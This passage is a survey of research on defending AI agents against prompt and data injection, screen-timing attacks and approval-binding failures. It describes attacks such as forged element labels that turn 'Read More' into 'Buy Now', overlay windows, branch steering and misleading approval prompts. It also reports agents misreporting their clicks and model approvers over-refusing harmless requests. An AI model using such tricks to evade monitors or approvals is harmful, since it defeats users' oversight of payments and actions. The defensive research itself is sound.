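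Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on SIREN, their own benchmark, which includes 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages. With Qwen3-max as the agent, 73.83% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, 36.70% with MELON, 32.64% with DRIFT, 25.34% with CaMeL and 8.13% with VIGIL. None of 949 attacks planted in ordinary data, such as emails, succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL protects its planning model from the data but not from a false tool description, which may explain the difference.

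With Gemini-2.5-pro and no attack, VIGIL completed only 40.82% of tasks, compared with 65.31% for the unprotected agent. Its constraints are also only as specific as the request. VIGIL can clearly test 9082 if the user asks it to "pay the account in our supplier register", but not if the request is just "pay this invoice", which doesn't specify the right account.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly the same invoice problem. A user asks for a payment to account B, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C. Under *PROVISO*, trusted sources, such as the user's request and the company's policy, must authorise the operation and its target. Outside documents may supply other arguments, such as the amount.

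PROVISO uses a small neural network instead of applying this principle as a fixed rule. The network receives the trusted text, the outside text, the proposed payment to C and an alternative, which may be a refusal or a payment to B. Each input is marked with its role. The network is trained on past examples with known outcomes to estimate how safe and useful each option is, and PROVISO carries out the one with the higher score. When the alternative is a payment to B, PROVISO can therefore stop the attack and still pay the supplier.

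In a payment test built on AgentDojo's banking tools, the notes and ledger links that the agent read contradicted the authorised invoice in a quarter of the cases. PROVISO achieved 88.48% utility, with unsafe transfers below 0.4%. When Yan and colleagues disabled the step in which the network compares the sources and then rereads them, utility fell to 78.54%, and the loss was greatest where the sources conflicted.

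These results depend on training for the particular setting. Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed to fool it. A company would need labelled examples from its own payment system. PROVISO also has to try two full courses of action in a copy of that system before it can choose between them. VIGIL needs no such training but relies more on a language model's judgement. Neither study used FactAuthBench, so their figures don't show how VIGIL or PROVISO compares with AuthorityFlow on parameter poisoning.

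### When the trusted record is wrong

If an attacker changes the account in the supplier register to 9082, provenance tracking accepts the payment. The register supports the number, so S is 1. The register is also an authorised source for the account, so Auth is 1. CaMeL accepts the payment too, because the number carries the tag of a trusted source. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker can't modify protected records.

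Zhang and colleagues classify a false statement from an authorised source as misinformation rather than prompt injection, and say that detecting it ordinarily requires independent evidence. For instance, if the user asks only for the buyer's stated reason for a refund, the buyer is the authorised source, and an agent that repeats a false reason has done the task correctly. For a changed register entry, the independent evidence could be the bank's check of the account holder's name or an earlier copy of the register.

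### Values built from several sources

Sometimes the value in the call appears in none of the sources. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the user wants to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and an attacker adds a false correction to the transaction's total. If the dinner cost 120 euros and the correction changes that to 1,200, the agent transfers 600 euros, a number that a search of the documents wouldn't find. The monitor has to work back from the 600 to the total and check where the total came from.

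AuthorityFlow recognises wrong values by tracing arguments to intermediate facts. When Wang and colleagues removed that step, the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 82.64% to 56.94%, because the method could no longer justify many correct values.

Strict rules for combining labels also block legitimate payments. If the amount is the invoice total minus a discount that the supplier offered by email, the whole amount is labelled with the email's low trust level. Santos-Grueiro handles such cases with what he calls a typed release, in which a trusted program checks a value from an untrusted source and approves it for one particular argument. The program could, for example, compare the discount in the email with the contract and, if they match, release it for use in the amount. The email still could not be used to set the account number.

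In a test on 100 workflows with 270 steps, this idea produced no false alarms. However, the tester wrote the policies himself, and writing them takes care. A first audit of the policies for 24 kinds of operation with 149 arguments produced 18 findings, such as a release that wasn't limited to one argument or an approval expressed in ordinary language. A checking program that is too lenient would approve a false discount, which the monitor would then treat as legitimate.

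Automatic labelling is another weak point. When Fan and colleagues supplied PACT with correct labels, it stopped every attack and completed every task in their diagnostic tests. But on 20 real tools, the automatic version correctly identified the provenance of only 77.4% of the values. Some of these errors only block a harmless call, because PACT defaults to the more cautious label when the provenance is unclear. But if it labels an untrusted value as trusted, that value gets through.

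### When the user leaves the choice to outside text

Provenance helps least when the user wants an outside source to determine the value. If the request is "pay this invoice to the account in the supplier's latest email", the email has authority over the account number, and 9082 passes both parts of AuthorityFlow's check. Users often delegate like this without saying so. *APEX* gives the example of a request to pay Alice that doesn't include her account number. The agent has to find the number somewhere, so a monitor can't block the payment just because the number came from a tool.

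The same email can be legitimate for one request and an attack for another, so a monitor can't rely on the wording of outside text alone. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested injection classifiers on pairs of businesslike emails that differed in a single clause, and the classifiers distinguished them little better than chance. To judge a clause that claims some approval, a monitor has to compare it with what the user delegated.

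An allowlist of payees limits this delegation because the agent can then take a payee's name from outside text, but not the account number. Similarly, the agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) takes personal details, such as a colleague's email address, from a contact book it keeps between tasks.

Other values exist only in the untrusted source. The same work gives the example of finding the code repository that provides a given function. The agent can check the repository's identifier only against the repository itself, so a rule that treats it as untrusted makes the task impossible. A first payment to a new supplier has the same problem, so the monitor has to either accept the invoice's values or hold the payment for separate confirmation.

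## How are changes caught when an agent works through a screen or clipboard?

Computer-use agents operate software by clicking and typing. To pay the supplier through the bank's website, such an agent clicks on a form, types or pastes the account number, and clicks a button to send it. It makes no `make_payment` call, so a monitor has no argument named "account" to trace.

Some of these agents receive a screenshot, and the model outputs coordinates, such as `click(450, 320)`. Others receive a text summary of the page in which the harness has numbered every button, link and passage of text. If the model outputs "click element 14", the harness looks up the real element in a table that the model never receives. Phone agents often draw numbered boxes onto a screenshot and turn the model's choice into a tap, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*.

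A command such as "click element 14" or `click(450, 320)` doesn't describe the button being clicked. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a click at the same coordinates can be harmless or privileged, depending on what is on the screen. A log of clicks alone doesn't show whether the agent pressed "Cancel" or "Pay". To detect a substitution, a monitor also needs the screenshot or the table of elements from the moment of the click. Chen and colleagues note that commands and API calls are often easier to audit than clicks, although a single call may carry more authority.

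Agents also miss their targets without any interference. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in professional software, Liu, He and colleagues cite scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o and 43.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Both models are old, and newer ones probably do better. The same paper cites OSWorld-MCP for the claim that 56.7% of actions miss their target. That figure may be unreliable because OSWorld-MCP tests whole tasks, which can fail without a single misplaced click. None of these figures measures how often agents enter wrong values in forms.

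### "Read More" that meant "Buy Now"

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made agents confuse one page element with another. The user asked for a summary of the reviews on a shopping page. One planted review contained text that imitated the page summary's entry for a "Read More" button and gave it the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. The model chose that number to read the rest of the review. The harness looked up the number in its table, which was intact, and pressed "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.

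The planted review doesn't give the agent an order, and the agent keeps working on the user's task. It just mistakes a stranger's text for data from its own tool. Let I be the instructions, D_T the data the tool generates (such as element numbers) and D_U the text that strangers can write. An attacker adds D_A to the strangers' text, and the attack succeeds if

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

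The model behaves almost as if the tool itself had produced the attacker's text. An ordinary program separates list entries by strict rules and would reject a poor imitation, but language models rely on resemblance, so imitations with the wrong punctuation often worked too.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation before clicking, but the prompt showed only that the agent wanted to click an element, not which element or why. Someone who has asked for a summary of reviews expects a few clicks and has no reason to refuse one. If the prompt had taken its label from the harness's table, the user would have seen "Buy Now".

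Choi and colleagues used the same technique on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They forged the author of a comment, so that a stranger's command seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They also forged the record of a code review, so that the agent started to accept code it had never read. All three agents asked for approval, but they justified the action with plausible reasoning based on the forged data.

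Across six models from 2025, the attack on web page data succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of attempts. ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted it because Atlas labels elements with random strings instead of consecutive numbers. When Choi and colleagues added random labels in their own tests, attackers who guessed wrong or didn't guess never succeeded, while those given the correct label succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts. Random labels therefore protect the agent only if the attacker can't predict or obtain them.

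They also ran 108 data injections on an agent using GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, where agents use tool calls rather than clicks:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts actions by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

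Planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same unprotected agent, so an agent's resistance to them does not predict its resistance to false data. A classifier trained on prompt injections flagged none of the 108 attacks. Another defence, which uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's request, flagged 14 but identified the real cause in only one. The random tags failed mainly when the attacker added a fake entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction among those it was adding up.

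OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. In July 2026, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had not been informed of any shipped or planned fix.

### A screen that changes after the decision

An agent can also identify the right button but press the wrong one if the screen changes while the model is processing the screenshot. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

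This can go wrong without an attacker. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent has decided to click. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the page the agent checked and s_u the page on which it acts, the action has changed its meaning when

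Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked on coordinates hit the wrong element when the layout moved. Agents that named an element usually avoided this, because the click failed if the element had disappeared. But naming the element doesn't help when the element stays the same and the effect of clicking it changes. In one case, the user allowed the agent to spend up to $600 on a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding, but the "Buy" button didn't change.

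Xu tested deliberate changes with a program running on the user's computer without administrator rights. One second after the screenshot, the program brought a hidden window to the front, covering the "Place Order" button. Claude's click landed on the attacker's window in all 45 trials, and Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order". GPT-4o clicked the window in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none. They missed it only because they aimed slightly lower, and an attacker could move the window to match.

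In another test, Xu covered the page with a transparent layer that caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address. This also worked in all 45 trials with Claude, and the screen looked identical before and after.

Phones also have a gap between when an agent chooses an action and when that action takes effect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested six Android agents with an attack called action rebinding, in which a tap chosen for one screen takes effect on another. Each agent could be exploited on at least 10 of the 15 tasks, which included installing an app.

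### Identifying the target again before the click

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It compares the 160-by-160-pixel square around the click point with the same square in the first screenshot, then compares the rest of the screen and the list of open windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used overlays or swapped windows, and added less than a tenth of a second per click. Only the comparison of the small square detected the swapped windows, because the attacker's hidden window was already on the list at the time of the first screenshot.

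Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but so few runs can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 10%. The desktop was also quiet during these runs. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed, and a playing video would easily exceed that. The check flagged the transparent layer in only one of 45 trials, and an unrelated flicker in the browser caused that alarm.

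Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure instead of its appearance. From the moment the agent observes the page, two standard browser functions record elements that appear or disappear, changes to text and attributes, and changes in size. Any recorded change cancels the click and alerts the user. This shortens the unprotected gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, and they report that it substantially reduced unintended actions. The monitor can detect changes that are invisible on the screen if it covers the right attributes. The attributes they name include the destination of a link but not of a form. A countdown on the page could also repeatedly cancel clicks, since its text keeps changing.

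The "Buy Now" attack leaves the page unchanged, so comparing the page with an earlier version can't detect it. The monitor would have to compare the element being clicked with the one the model believed it was clicking. For example, the harness could look up the element's real label, "Buy Now", and stop because the model had named "Read More". Choi and colleagues did not test this defence.

Liu, He and colleagues tested a related check that runs outside the agent. It compares the part of the screen around the click point with example pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the model's stated reason for the click with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. The test simulated one correct and three wrong clicks on each of 260 screenshots of professional software. The best version caught 87.4% of the wrong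 clicks and flagged 11.2% of the correct ones, so a task with 20 correct clicks would be interrupted about twice.

The picture comparison caught none of the harmful clicks on plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", because these buttons look the same whatever they send or confirm. The text comparison caught them all, because the model's reasoning revealed the harmful purpose. In the "Buy Now" attack, the model's reasoning is innocent, so the check would catch the click only if "Buy Now" was among the restricted pictures. The check also ignores typed text, so it would miss a wrong account number.

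A check that relies on screenshots also needs the screenshots to be genuine. Liu, He and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a compromised harness swapped the pictures of two buttons before the model saw them. The model clicked what looked like "Acknowledge Alert" and opened a reset of the administrator's credentials. On phones, some agents save the screenshot in shared storage, where another app with the right permission can alter it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that all five phone agents in their study were vulnerable to at least six of seven attacks. They recommend keeping screenshots in memory only.

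Even a check a tenth of a second before the click leaves time for something to change. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) moves the check for tool calls to the program that carries out the action. At the moment the effect becomes permanent, this program confirms that the action is unchanged and that the circumstances that justified it still hold. In a test with 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 had become invalid after the initial check. The program stopped all of them and let through all 5,899 valid ones. A version that checked only whether the action was unchanged let through 2,665 of the invalid ones.

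That weakness would be worse for clicks, because `click(140, 247)` stays the same whatever is under the pointer. A browser has no standard way to freeze a page while an agent checks it, so the website would have to confirm the circumstances when it receives the order. Shu's program also checks only the circumstances it can record. On an outside test suite with a wider range of attacks, 25% got through.

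### Form fields, requests and the clipboard

Suppose the agent copies the account number ending in 4417 from the supplier register, pastes it into the bank's form and clicks "Pay". Even if the agent always clicks in the right places, the number can change between the register and the form.

To protect the clipboard from malware, the harness can compare a digest of the text when it is copied with one taken just before pasting, much as a wallet program can compare addresses. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, for example if the user copied something else on the same computer, so the agent should copy the number again before anyone assumes an attack. No study appears to have tested clipboard integrity in AI agents. An agent that can read the page as text may not need the clipboard, because it can type the number directly.

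After the agent enters an account number in a form, the harness can read the field and compare its contents with the number the agent copied. This detects replaced clipboard contents, a digit the form dropped, and a number entered in the wrong field. Bank forms often insert spaces into account numbers, so the harness should convert both numbers to the same format before comparing them. The comparison can't detect a change made after the harness reads the field, such as when a script replaces the number as the agent clicks "Pay".

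To catch that script, a monitor has to examine the request, the message the browser sends to the website. The request contains a destination and the submitted values, which the monitor compares with the form shown on screen. This comparison would also have exposed the order that Xu redirected, because its request went to a different address. But legitimate websites may also change values by converting euros to cents, encrypting a password or adding hidden codes, so the monitor needs rules for each website to avoid false alarms.

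The table shows which changes each comparison would reveal in principle:

| What goes wrong with the account number | Clipboard at copy and paste | Field against copied number | Request against form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware replaces it on the clipboard | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The form drops the last digit | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A script replaces it on submission | Missed | Missed | Caught |
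| The agent copies it from a planted email | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An end-to-end check, like the one Saltzer and colleagues proposed, would compare the request directly with the copied number. This would catch the first three changes at once, but not the number from the planted email.

The defences of Xu, Jiang and colleagues, and Liu, He and colleagues all act before the click, so their results don't show how well field or request comparisons would work. Xu suggests fingerprinting the page's structure as future work. This might reveal the transparent layer, but it hasn't been tested.

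### Plans written before the agent sees the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL's separation of planning from reading to computer use. The planning model writes the whole program before the system reads the screen, so the program has to cover many possibilities. The program queries a second model about the screen, for example whether a cookie banner is visible, and uses the answers to choose between branches. The second model also finds the coordinates of buttons. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo.

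As with the original CaMeL, planted text can't add a step to the program. A person can also inspect the plan before it runs.

But the second model still reads untrusted screens, and a false answer from it can send the program down the wrong branch or the click to the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step to find and close cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. CaMeL normally limits such damage with policies on where data may flow, but those policies are hard to apply to a click whose meaning depends on the screen, so Foerster and colleagues left them out.

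Attacks got past both of the extra checks tested. The first compared the screenshot with the page's structure. It blocked the fake banner in simple image advertisements, whose frames carried the label "Advertisement", but failed with another format that let the attacker replace the frame. The second used a different model to confirm the choice. That model couldn't reject fake banners without also rejecting many legitimate clicks, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past it even at a very cautious setting. Diverting a bank transfer would be harder than faking a cookie banner, because the attacker would have to predict a more specific plan and produce several consistent false answers.

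The protection also makes the agent less reliable. According to the study's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the protection. With it, the agent solved 62 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 31 on a single attempt. Five attempts are acceptable for changing a font, but an agent can't safely send a payment five times to get it right once.

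## Does approving an action ensure that the approved action runs?

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a payment, a deletion or an email to an outsider before carrying it out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined. A user who approves a payment of 1,250 euros to a supplier expects the harness to make exactly that payment. Whether it does depends on what the prompt showed, what the approval covered and what ran afterwards.

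Digital signatures raised this problem long before agents did. If a program displays one contract and signs another with the user's key, the signature is valid, but the user never agreed to the contract that was signed. The principle "what you see is what you sign" therefore requires the display to match what the signature covers. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) explains that banks and hardware wallets meet this requirement with a trusted display, which receives the payment details directly from a secure chip, bypassing software that malware could alter.

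An EU regulation from 2018 adds a requirement called dynamic linking for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee while authenticating, and the authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee. A code for paying 1,250 euros to the account ending in 4417 therefore can't be used to pay the account ending in 9082.

Kodathala and colleagues combine these ideas into a test for agents, in which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. Weng calls a similar property consent integrity and argues that it is harder to achieve with agents because the program that describes the action to the user may itself be compromised, and the real action may be a shell command that few users can read.

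### Where an approval can fail

The approval prompt may misrepresent the action. In an attack that the security firm Checkmarx named Lies-in-the-Loop, a compromised agent describes a dangerous command as harmless, or surrounds it with enough harmless text to push the dangerous part off the screen. According to Weng, the vendors who received the report considered the attack outside their threat models.

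A prompt can also be misleading if it omits what distinguishes two actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested the Model Context Protocol's form prompts, in which the tool's server writes the text the user sees. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both ran after the user accepted. Under the protocol's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different kind of prompt for sensitive actions.

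Even when the prompt describes the action accurately, the user's approval may not be tied to that action. A one-time code shows that someone has the user's phone or code generator, but not which payment they meant to approve. If the user types the code into the agent's chat, a compromised agent can use it to approve a different payment. An approval for a whole session isn't tied to a specific action either, so a compromised agent can use it for actions the user didn't intend.

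Finally, after the user approves a call, something may replace it or run it twice. Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) documented such replacements in released agent products. The security firm Wiz reported a related problem in coding agents, where the approval prompt showed one file but the path led to another.

### From the tool call to a signature on the phone

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to measure what each safeguard contributes. It puts a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for those services, so the agent can't make a payment without the gateway.

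When the agent sends a `make_payment` call, the gateway first puts it into a canonical form, Δ, which contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, every recipient, the session and an expiry time. The gateway makes file paths absolute and converts email addresses to lower case. It rejects any argument that the tool doesn't declare, and any call with more than one amount, because a large payment paired with a negative one could pass a check on their total. It then computes the digest *h* of Δ.

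A policy determines whether the gateway allows the call, refuses it or requests the user's approval. To request approval, the gateway stores Δ and sends an approval card directly to the user's phone. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending approval.

The gateway's own code draws the card from Δ, following rules that address the display attacks:

- The title lists every recipient, including blind copies.
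- Values appear with their types, and invisible characters appear as visible markers.
- Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section, where they can't pass for the card's own labels.
- The agent's explanation is folded away in a box marked as untrusted.

If the user approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device. The signature covers

c = H(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})),

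where H and JCS are the digest function and canonical form introduced earlier. The tag names the protocol version, *id* identifies this approval, *n* is a number used only once, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time. Because *h* is part of *c*, a signature for 4417 doesn't fit a call with 9082.

The agent then returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored. If the agent resends the arguments and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway runs nothing. The gateway's own work takes a few milliseconds per step.

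Unlike a hardware wallet, the phone doesn't display what it signs, so the user relies on the gateway's web page to show a card that matches the payment being signed. A malicious page could still show one payment and obtain a signature for another.

Kodathala and colleagues made this assumption explicit in a formal proof, which they checked with the protocol analysis program Tamarin. Their proof that the user approved every executed action depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, only the owner can register the first passkey, and the page is honest. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

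The paper does not present this kind of approval as new. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already ties an approval to a digest of the whole action. In the paper's tests, the toolkit rejected calls that changed after approval, but it let an agent open 50 approval requests without hitting a limit.

### Approval in ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build harnesses. They tested nine and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure binding in eight by changing the call after approval and checking what ran.

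| Result | Runtimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted changes | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen, Model Context Protocol SDK | The approved action ran, or the runtime rejected the changed one |
| Partly resisted | Google ADK | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but someone able to write to its session store could change the arguments |
| Allowed changes | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI | Changed arguments ran under the old approval |

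LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in their saved state when the approval arrives. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, a later piece of the developer's code can change arguments that an earlier piece approved, which the researchers consider a minor gap. *Loopjacking* reported the problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

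In five runtimes, restoring an earlier saved state also let the same approval authorise a second execution. The researchers could measure repeated requests in seven runtimes, none of which limited them. In five of those seven, a single model response raised 20 pending approvals. By their reading, none of the ten runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could later verify.

The audit covers the approval functions that the runtimes provide, so a careful developer can close several of these gaps. It has no results for Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, because the researchers wrote test procedures for them but didn't run them.

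### Binding and trusted cards under attack

Kodathala and colleagues then compared ASU with weaker designs in scripted attacks. When an approval didn't name the action, a compromised agent could always replace the arguments, reuse the approval for a second payment, extend a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirect an approved file path. All four attacks failed against ASU. The design almost guarantees this result, since the gateway runs a call only if its digest is signed or a standing permission covers it.

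Binding doesn't help if the user approves the wrong call. To test this, the researchers replayed 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo. The agent claimed to be making the call the user wanted but requested the attacker's call instead. A simulated approver compared what it saw with the task.

When the approver saw the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%), even though the gateway ran exactly the call that the agent requested. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded (0% to 11%). In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to zero. The remaining successful attacks were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

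Unlike a person, the simulated approver never overlooks a difference. A second simulated approver, which believed the agent's explanation whenever one was visible, let through 54% of the attacks even with the trusted card, and 5% after the researchers removed the explanation.

Dynamic linking covers the right fields for a bank transfer, but other actions need a card that shows all of their fields. In other tests with an imperfect approver and truthful descriptions, a card with only the payee and the amount let through 20% of the attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. An attacker's email may have no amount, and the harm may lie in its text or in an extra recipient.

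### Language models as approvers

Some harnesses send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a large payment the user had asked for. Each model saw the user's request and either the agent's description or the trusted card.

One attack added a blind copy to the email to the user's boss. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the copy, and refused it when shown the card, which listed both addresses in its title. One model approved the description because the described action matched the request exactly, then refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

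The models refused 30% of all attacks when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. They caught every hidden recipient, forged description and padded command with the card, but none from the description alone, because it contained no sign of them. Removing the agent's explanation from the card made almost no difference to the models, but it did affect the simulated approver that believed the explanation.

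They did worst on small visible changes, such as an account number with two digits swapped or a lookalike domain, and still approved 12% of those when judging from the card. An ordinary program with the right account number would catch every swapped digit, so there is little reason to leave that comparison to a model.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when given the description. Most of these refusals resulted from the test's design, which used text such as `<report placeholder>` in place of real content in emails and uploads. This text appeared on the card but not in the description, and the models gave it as their reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the false alarm rate would have been about 2%.

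The models could compare the card with the request when the request included the relevant details, such as the boss's address. If the request is only "pay this invoice" and the call contains 9082, the approver may have nothing to compare it with. ASU's policy can trigger a prompt for a first-time recipient, which would at least draw attention to the new account.

### Repeated requests and a second device

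A compromised agent can keep asking until someone approves. In a simulation with an imperfect approver and no limits, this always worked. ASU allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Limits reduce the number of attempts without making the approver more careful. For example, an approver who overlooks a wrong recipient one time in five has a probability of

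1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

of approving at least one of three bad requests.

Prompting less often can let attacks through without approval. In another simulation, each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted about everything and in 62% when it never prompted. When it prompted only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. All these figures depend on assumed rates of inattention, so they don't predict what real users would do.

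Standing permissions also reduce the number of prompts. Wang, Li and Tian warn that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do without the user noticing. ASU's standing permissions fix the recipient and account, and limit the amount and the number of uses. But in the simulations, a careless approver who accepted such a permission also accepted its later uses, and one attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%.

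The phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer performed the same as ASU in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three comparisons differed because only ASU offered standing permissions. This result follows from the test set-up, in which no attack took control of the computer's display. A separate device protects against malware that takes control of the display, and its signature gives a bank or an auditor evidence of what the user approved.

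### What people approve

Kodathala and colleagues' study had no human participants. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. In many of their cases, even a perfectly accurate card would not reveal the problem.

In one case, the user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the agent would send the same email that the reviewer approved. The reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

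Each participant used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests. That gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
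| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect in a sentence (for example, that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice rows). It links this sentence to the recorded steps that support it. The participant then judges whether the effect is allowed.

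Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the data are compatible with no benefit. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, participants made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each interface.

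Participants who saw only the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. This is consistent with the models' 98% catch rate with the trusted card, because two thirds of the violations in Hossain and colleagues' study were not visible in the call itself. The participants were unpaid volunteers who knew neither the companies nor the files, and half of all requests were unsafe. People may pay less attention when only one request in hundreds is unsafe.

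A monitor can handle some of these cases without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built one that records every file's sources, much as PACT does for individual values. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of attacks that caused an unauthorised effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% with one small model and from 48.3% to 5.8% with another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless runs out of 120. When parts of the record were missing, however, the monitor detected fewer violations, and blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%.

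### Cards for shell commands

An approval card for a payment needs only a few fields, and anyone can read them. For a shell command, trusted code must work out the command's effect before showing it. Weng's prototype decodes disguised text, reads the scripts a command would start, and tracks whether a file came from the internet. If a command downloads a program and runs it, the card shows this in plain words. If the prototype can't determine the effect, it marks the command as uninspectable and prompts the user.

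Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It identified a specific danger in 405 commands and marked 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133 (10.0%) passed without a prompt, and all of them used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Many of these commands wrote to a folder for temporary files, which the prototype treated as harmless.

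On 28,798 examples of normal use from another public catalogue, the prototype marked 87.0% as uninspectable, usually because the program wasn't on its list. Only 4.1% ran without a prompt. A longer list would reduce interruptions, but it would also let more misuse through. A coding agent uses far fewer programs than the 6,503 in that catalogue, so a list made for one project might do better than this one did.

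The prototype also ties each approval to a digest of the exact command, and it blocked all three replacements that Weng tried. But this protection works only if the agent has no other way to run commands and cannot draw over the prompt or answer it. A real product would need the operating system to enforce both conditions.

### The same call with a different effect

An unchanged call can still do something the user didn't approve. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Suppose the user approves an email to the accounts team's mailing list when it has three members, and someone adds an outsider to the list before the email goes out. The call and its digest are the same, but the outsider also receives the email. The paper proposes EffectGuard, which tries out a risky action first to find its concrete effect, so that the user can approve the effect itself.

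*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties the approval to the state of the business data and to a single execution. If the user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the old approval no longer authorises the payment. Shu's program makes a similar check when an effect becomes permanent.

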